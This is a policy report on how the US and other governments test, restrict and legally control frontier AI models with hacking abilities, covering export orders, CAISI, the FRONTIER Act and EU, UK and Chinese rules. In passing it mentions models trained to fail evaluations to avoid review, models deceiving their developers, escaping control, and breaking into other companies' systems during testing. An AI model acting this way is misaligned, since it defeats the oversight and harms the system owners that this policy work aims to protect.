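The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017, after allegations that attackers had exploited flaws the government had kept secret, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

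An agency must submit any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, as *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains. A board weighs the benefits of disclosure against the flaw's value for intelligence and other operations. Its members come from the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. If the board votes to disclose, the government notifies the maker within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). The NSA also serves as the board's secretariat, so it receives the submissions and must produce an annual public report.

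The process seems to cover a flaw that nobody else knows of when the NSA uses a model under review to find it. Whether it covers a flaw that a developer finds and reports to the government is less clear, because the government did not discover it. The board also has no role in deciding whether a model is covered, how long the government keeps it or which partners get access next.

The number of flaws is another problem. GPT-6 Cyber found 1,726 reproducible flaws in Linux alone. Spending 15 minutes on each would take the board about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks. Healey and Daniel think the process must change because AI will find many more flaws.

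The process is also a policy and not a law, so any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen", as one critic put it in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). A simpler rule for reviews would require the government to report to the software's maker every flaw it finds by using an unreleased model. The NSA would lose some useful flaws, but it could still search for others after the model's release, as an ordinary customer.

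### CAISI's money and independence

As a civilian body, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. In June, OpenAI called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

But CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House asked a new director, who had worked at Anthropic, to resign days into the job. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with the company. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

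The White House has also taken more control of CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage it, according to CNA. In June, officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order. White House officials also had it remove its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

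In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that officials could change or tone down findings to please the tech industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. In October, a White House official had cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for moving CAISI's leaders closer to the White House.

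No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed. But outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change without published reports. The public knows of CAISI's reported praise for Fable 5's safeguards, for example, only because Anthropic mentioned it, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in doing so.

### The argument over secrecy

Developers can train for a published test, and a company that wanted to avoid the review could teach its model to fail the tasks. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) adds that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A detailed report could also help attackers if it described a working attack on unpatched software.

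Secrecy also hides mistakes. AISI disclosed the set-up error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could take it into account. If the American benchmark has a similar error, only people with access to the benchmark can find it. Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, a role. A developer whose staff lack security clearances may not learn enough about its model's score to appeal.

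Smaller developers are worse off than the largest companies, which at least saw the framework. Twenty-eight organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to publish it, in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security, but ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warn that sharing the rules only with the biggest companies could entrench those companies' position. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had already objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

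The case for secrecy is strong for test questions, answers and unpatched flaws. It is much weaker for definitions, procedures and the rules for choosing partners, since knowing those would not help anyone break into a computer. The case for keeping the exact threshold secret is somewhere in between, because developers who knew it could aim just below it.

### Outside assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. This slightly overstates the NSA's control, since the agency sets the standard jointly with the Treasury and CISA, but no outsider checks the result.

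The federation, a policy research group, wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Such centres exist to give agencies research skills that neither the government nor the private sector can effectively provide alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. They might therefore be reluctant to contradict the NSA in public,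 even if they corrected a bad benchmark in private. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department instead. This would make the assessors more independent of the NSA, but the laboratory would take time to build.

The October proposal borrows from FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Traditionally, a cloud company hired an outside assessor, and officials then reviewed the results. By late 2024 more than a hundred services were waiting for that review, which took a year on average. FedRAMP had more than 80 staff, but fewer than 20 worked on assessments. Its managers moved almost everyone to assessments, cleared the backlog in six months and cut the average review time to under 30 days, according to Federal News Network's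 *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026).

A year's wait would be useless for AI models because open-weight models catch up in about five months. Outside assessors would therefore help only if the agencies had enough staff to act on their findings. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reports that the cost of FedRAMP's traditional process also kept out smaller companies. Small AI developers would not face the same barrier if the government paid the assessors.

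### Criteria for trusted partners

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means they would depend on what an organisation does. Organisations that maintain widely used software or run a power grid might qualify if they can protect their accounts and act on what the model finds.

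Officials approved 111 organisations for Mythos Preview without publishing a standard that others could try to meet. With published criteria, a small hospital or a foreign software maintainer could at least make its case. A hostile state could also set up a front company to meet them, so officials would still need background checks and should keep the methods used in those checks secret. An organisation that meets the criteria but fails the check should be able to ask for a second opinion from someone not involved in the check.

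### What officials could publish

Officials could publish the framework's definitions and procedures, the kinds of hacking the benchmark measures, and how many attempts and tokens each model gets. AISI already publishes similar details about its ranges. Officials could also release a practice test that resembles the secret one, so that small developers could estimate how their models would score. If a model did far better on the practice test than on the secret one, testers would have reason to suspect that it had memorised answers.

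After each review, officials could publish the model's name and version, who tested it, whether the rules covered it, and whether they had asked for a delay and broadly why. Attackers would learn little from this that they couldn't already learn from developers' announcements, such as OpenAI's about GPT-6 Astra. The developer should privately receive the exact score and the reasons for the decision, and be able to appeal to people who did not run the test.

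Working attacks should stay secret until software makers have released patches and owners have had time to install them. Officials could publish old test tasks once open-weight models can solve them, because by then the tasks no longer identify unusually dangerous models.

Officials could also publish each year how many flaws the government found while reviewing models and how many it reported to software makers. The public could then see whether the NSA was keeping many of the flaws for itself. An auditor with a security clearance, perhaps from the Government Accountability Office, would have to confirm the numbers.

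## What legal powers could make testing and restriction binding?

Congress has not passed a law specifically allowing the government to stop the release of an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export controls, which mainly govern goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. Many lawyers doubt that these controls apply to people who use a model over the internet, and no court has settled the question. Several bills would give the government clearer authority, but none had become law by early December 2026.

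### The two grounds for the June order

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, whereas a new export rule normally goes through public comment. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, often before announcing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign person. In export law, that term excludes permanent residents of the United States but includes an engineer in California on a work visa.

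Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

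The order is lawful only if export law controls AI models and counts letting a foreigner use one as an export. The two provisions must also be broad enough to support a worldwide ban.

### Is a model a controlled item?

The regulations cover commodities, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 would have controlled models' weights (their parameters), but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Lutnick's letter did not identify the controlled items that people would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

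In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority plausible. He distinguishes between the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive the weights of a closed model, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees.

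A model's outputs are a more promising target. If a model writes code or instructions needed to use controlled hacking software, that text could itself be "technology". However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular outputs. The letter also covered answers the models had not yet written.

Anthropic could also have invoked the regulations' exemption for software that is already widely available to the public. That exemption seems to suit an open-weight model better than Fable 5, whose users never got a copy. Export law may therefore be weakest against the models that are hardest to recall. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints. Inspectors can't track a downloaded file the way they can track a shipment of chips by serial number.

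### Is remote use an export?

In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the advice is still on the department's website and that companies have widely relied on it. Under that advice, someone in Toronto who prompts Fable 5 has used a service rather than imported a model.

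The rule for foreigners inside the United States supports the same conclusion. Releasing technology or source code to them counts as an export to their home country, but the department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

The government could answer that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from it, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

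In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses, like much of what they already cover. The department can also revise its own advice. But its position would be stronger if it had announced and explained the change before telling a company to comply the same day.

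The Remote Access Security Act would fill part of this gap. According to BillTrack50, it would let the department control a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network if that access poses a serious risk to national security. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Rozenshtein thinks the House acted because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. If so, the vote is evidence against the department's reading of the existing law, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

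The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a similar bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. It had made no further progress by June, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, and there is no sign that it has become law since. More recent efforts have focused on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the department issued an interim rule about Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips abroad, and that lawmakers were trying to add limits on remote access to chips to the annual defence bill. Neither measure addresses foreigners' use of American models. Even if passed, the Remote Access Security Act would not settle whether a model is a controlled item.

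### Does a worldwide ban fit the rule?

Section 744.22 covers military intelligence services in a defined set of countries, but the June order applied a licence requirement to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls such a broad requirement unprecedented.

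Anthropic's inability to check its users' nationality supports better identity checks at least as well as it supports a ban on foreigners. A narrower order might have failed because a Chinese intelligence officer could easily open an account from a third country, but the same officer could also get around the ban by posing as an American. Section 4817 may be a better basis for a worldwide rule, because its central test is whether a technology is essential to national security, but it helps the government only if a model counts as technology.

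### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

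The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion then dropped its claims. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful, and the department could send another company a similar letter. A restriction that lasts less than three weeks will often end before a judge can rule on it.

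### Other existing powers

**Government purchasing.** Agencies could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had submitted it for testing. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) warns that standards from the voluntary review could later become requirements in government contracts. Such a requirement would give companies that want federal business a strong reason to take part but would have little effect on a developer that sells only to private customers.

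The government's dispute with Anthropic shows that there are limits on how it can use its purchasing power. After the company refused to let the military use Claude for certain purposes, the Pentagon called it a supply chain risk and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public (2026). She had said at a hearing in July that the government's position seemed to conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still before an appeals court, Fortune (2026) reported. Agencies can presumably still set the same testing requirement for every supplier, but singling out a company they are in a dispute with is much riskier.

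**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It may suit online services better than export law does, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis for the June order, because the act protects informational materials. An existing emergency order on communications technology doesn't fit well either, since it is meant to control imports.

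The **Defense Production Act**, a Cold War law, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report their safety tests, and a later president could do the same. The law seems much less suited to stopping a release, because its main purpose is to get companies to produce what the country needs.

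**State law.** California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. California's law, SB 53, also requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Companies can be fined for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks, so California can fine a developer that promised to test every model for hacking ability and did not. But neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

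### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill grew out of a 269-page draft that they released in June and then split into 11 bills.

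The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger developers. Every developer would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when releasing it. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly outside audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an independent verification organisation.

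These organisations would need a licence from a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The organisations would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The official could revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete or if it had approved models that turned out not to be safe enough. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no requirement for a developer to pass a test before release or to give the government early access. The bill would therefore not make the 30-day review compulsory.

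It would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model through an emergency order. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, serious crimes without human oversight, or a model escaping control. An order would work as follows:

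1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary has to explain why in writing.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order can replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew that order only after making a new finding.
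4. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

Anthropic would have been better off under these rules in June, because the order would have had to describe the danger and state what would end it. But court review might still have come too late. Except on constitutional claims, judges could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, nearly four weeks longer than Fable 5 was offline. Until then, Anthropic could have appealed only to the Secretary or to a hearing officer the Secretary chose.

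The bill might also not have applied, because officials would have had to argue that Amazon's bypass could soon contribute to dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. The 2025 espionage campaign might not have met that standard either, since stealing secrets can greatly benefit a foreign government without causing measurable property damage. A small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below the computing threshold, in which case an emergency order could not cover it.

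Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the emergency power. This rule is meant to stop the Secretary from using another law to avoid the hearing and the time limits. But in June Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Officials could argue that the FRONTIER Act would still allow an export order on that ground.

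Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems especially important for hacking, because owners of vulnerable systems need weeks or months to install patches. Holding back the model may achieve little once an attack is imminent.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their frontier models. If they found an imminent danger, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and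 no other agency could suspend it.

The draft's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, which press reports often emphasised, is the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is that a judge would have to agree before the government could block anything.

| | Export order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
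| What officials must show | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence, or a technology essential to national security | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| When a court gets involved | Only if someone sues | After a final order | Before any restriction |
| Outside evaluators | None | Need a licence | Must register, with no common licensing standard |
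| State laws | No effect | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides some state rules; Anthropic has promised changes |

Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from officials acting on a grudge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency and rulemaking powers, but better on auditors' access to information. He says even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit the government's emergency and rulemaking powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly.

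Judges can act within a day or two in an emergency, so going to court need not be slow if officials have their evidence ready. Getting the evidence could take longer, because Anthropic wants an independent evaluator's assessment to back any request to the court. In June the warning came from Amazon, so under the draft an evaluator would probably have had to confirm the problem before a judge could act.

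Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote about what may be a more serious flaw, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). The judge would have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, but would not have to weigh the harm to the public of leaving a dangerous model available. If Calvin has read the text correctly, this would tilt the decision towards the developer. Requiring the judge to consider the public's interest too would fix this and still leave the decision to the judge.

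The draft would also let developers choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Without a common licensing standard, a developer could look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised on 18 October to propose safeguards against this, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). He also said the company would reconsider the harm threshold and rewrite the section on state laws. He defended the role of judges but accepted that the standard for using the power must not be so high that the government can never meet it.

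David Sacks raised the opposite objection to the draft, arguing that it would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups. Anthropic based the draft on a framework it published in June, whose threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. But Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, which would exempt most start-ups.

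### What could pass

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. Instead, Trahan was rewriting the bill by the end of November and might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require more incident reports.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. In September they were considering whether to make developers show that they take reasonable care to prevent harm, and whether to let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The auditing power would come closer to compulsory government testing than anything in the FRONTIER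 Act. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) cited sources who thought the senators' bill was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Frank Pallone is in line to lead the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. But Democrats will have only 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. A binding law therefore probably needs either his support or many Republican votes.

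### Enforcement

A government can enforce a testing rule only if it learns about the models and incidents the rule covers. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The clause on loss of control has no exception for tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act's reporting rule would probably not have covered that incident.

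Reports from developers are not enough, because a company may not notice an incident or may play it down. The licensed verifiers could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. But their reports to the government would be exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders would find it hard to judge the verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would set minimum requirements, but developers would write their own frameworks and verifiers would propose their own methods. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants Congress to go further and have the government set binding safety standards.

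The bill's fines could reach $1 million per violation per day for most offences, and $10 million for defying an emergency order. A company that had just passed the $5 billion revenue threshold would earn an average of about $4.6 million a day, so the larger fine would be more than twice its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine would be about 7 percent of a day's revenue. Criminal penalties for wilful violations may therefore do more to deter the largest developers.

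Whistleblowers matter most for models that a company uses only internally, since outsiders may not know these models exist. California protects employees who report violations of SB 53 or a serious danger to the public. The FRONTIER Act's official summary lists no whistleblower protection, and Anthropic's draft would leave the subject to the states. Unless Congress added a national rule, employees' protection could depend on where they work.

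The current voluntary schemes have none of these tools. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government argues in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that such agreements should be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Signatories of the White House Accord say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, so the government has no clear promise to enforce. Officials could instead put testing dates, access rights and penalties into a contract with each developer.

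For now, companies take part partly because they want government business and good relations with officials, and partly because they fear another order like the one in June. That threat can work even if the June order was unlawful, because a developer whose best model is offline loses sales every day and has a strong reason to negotiate instead of spending months in court.

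## What do other governments do, and how do US restrictions affect them?

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning. Other governments have little power to prevent this. Britain has some of the best testers in the world but no legal right to access models. The European Union has legal powers, but mainly over models that developers offer in Europe. China checks AI services before they open to the public, but mostly for banned content.

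### How Britain gets models to test

UK AISI can't make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on goodwill and that only new legislation would change that. Developers benefit from cooperating, because AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities while testing models before release. An MP asked in 2025 whether the government would make such testing compulsory. The minister replied that it would bring forward AI legislation (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*), but testing was still voluntary more than a year later.

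Without a developer's help, AISI can download open-weight models and pay to use public ones. But a public model comes with its safeguards on, which limits what testers can measure. AISI can't buy access to a restricted model like Mythos 5.1.

### The loss of access in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

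On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

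Mint reports that a senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim, since tests of Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems. The official also said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", but Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its September launch. So the policy was either newer than the official implied or loose enough to allow British testing before release.

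It is also unclear whether the decision on Mythos 5.1 was made at Washington's request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says it was. But Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times, reports that some British officials suspected this but could not confirm it. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

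On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give models to AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher writes that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the real gap may have been longer.

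Access to OpenAI's models seems to be working again. OpenAI says AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale about two weeks before AISI published its results on 1 December, according to TRT Haber. There is no public sign that AISI has tested Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, told followers that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Britain could require developers to have a model tested before selling it there. That would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. A testing requirement could also force a company to choose between obeying British law and obeying the White House, and most companies would probably give up British sales rather than defy their own government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair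 Institute, a think tank, thinks any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "is unserious".

Money is less of a problem for the UK. Its latest Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defence, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### The European Union's rules

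The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, which could allow it to cover a small model trained specifically for hacking. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

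Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to test their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

A code of practice published in July 2025 covers hacking in more detail. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks, including the risk that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they would accept, then test how close the model comes to that limit. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators, and they send the Commission's AI Office a report by about the time the model goes on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025.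 Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it or outside experts can test a model through an online interface or with access to the source code. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

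No American agency has powers comparable to the AI Office's under a law written for AI. But developers don't need the office's approval before a launch, so it may not test a model until customers are already using it. The duties also cover open-weight models with systemic risk, which the American framework leaves out, although a recall would not reach downloaded copies.

The Act's duties for these models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market. If Anthropic offers a model only to American organisations, the AI Office probably can't demand to test it. An American restriction can therefore keep a model from European testers as well as customers, even though someone who stole the model could still use it against European networks.

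The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 through negotiation instead. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, but the two sides spent months discussing the terms, and the June order complicated the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. These reports concern ENISA, so they don't show whether the AI Office has tested a restricted model.

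### China's registration and testing

China already requires something like approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, the company submits its own test results to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which also tests the model before allowing the service to launch.

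A national standard requires companies to test models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Companies must also have questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer, to catch models that refuse too little or too much. Most of the risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar problems, and a model could pass without anyone measuring whether it can write exploits.

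The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. The rules therefore seem poorly suited to a model that only selected partners can use, or to weights that people download abroad. Z.ai and Moonshot took precautions with their open-weight models, but they appear to have chosen these themselves.

Another Chinese rule is more directly related to hacking. Since September 2021, it has required makers of software and network equipment to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. If Chinese models find many more flaws, the government could learn of them before most users have a patch. The NSA's role in the American review raises the same worry.

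On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover training and internal testing, which is when American models broke into other companies' systems. But the agency only stated an intention, so it is still unclear whether developers would have to test for hacking ability or get approval before they publish a model's weights.

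### Access as part of national defence

Allies objected quickly to the June order. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), dated the next day, called on Australia's government to act. The European Commission said security measures should not discriminate against partners. A South Korean official later told MLex that American influence over releases had made the leading national AI safety institutes uneasy.

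Woodward and Rogoyski explain that losing a frontier model weakens a country's defences, because defenders increasingly use these models to find flaws and investigate attacks. The June order showed that the US government can take a model away within days. Attackers can still use open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts, so a country could lose the best models for defence while its enemies kept nearly equal ones.

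The authors suggest several remedies, none of which is enough on its own:

| Remedy | Benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train a national frontier model | Independence from foreign developers | A single training run could cost over $1 billion by 2027, and few countries have the staff or power supply |
| Run open-weight models on domestic computers | No foreign government can switch them off | They trail the best closed models, and the largest need specialised hardware |
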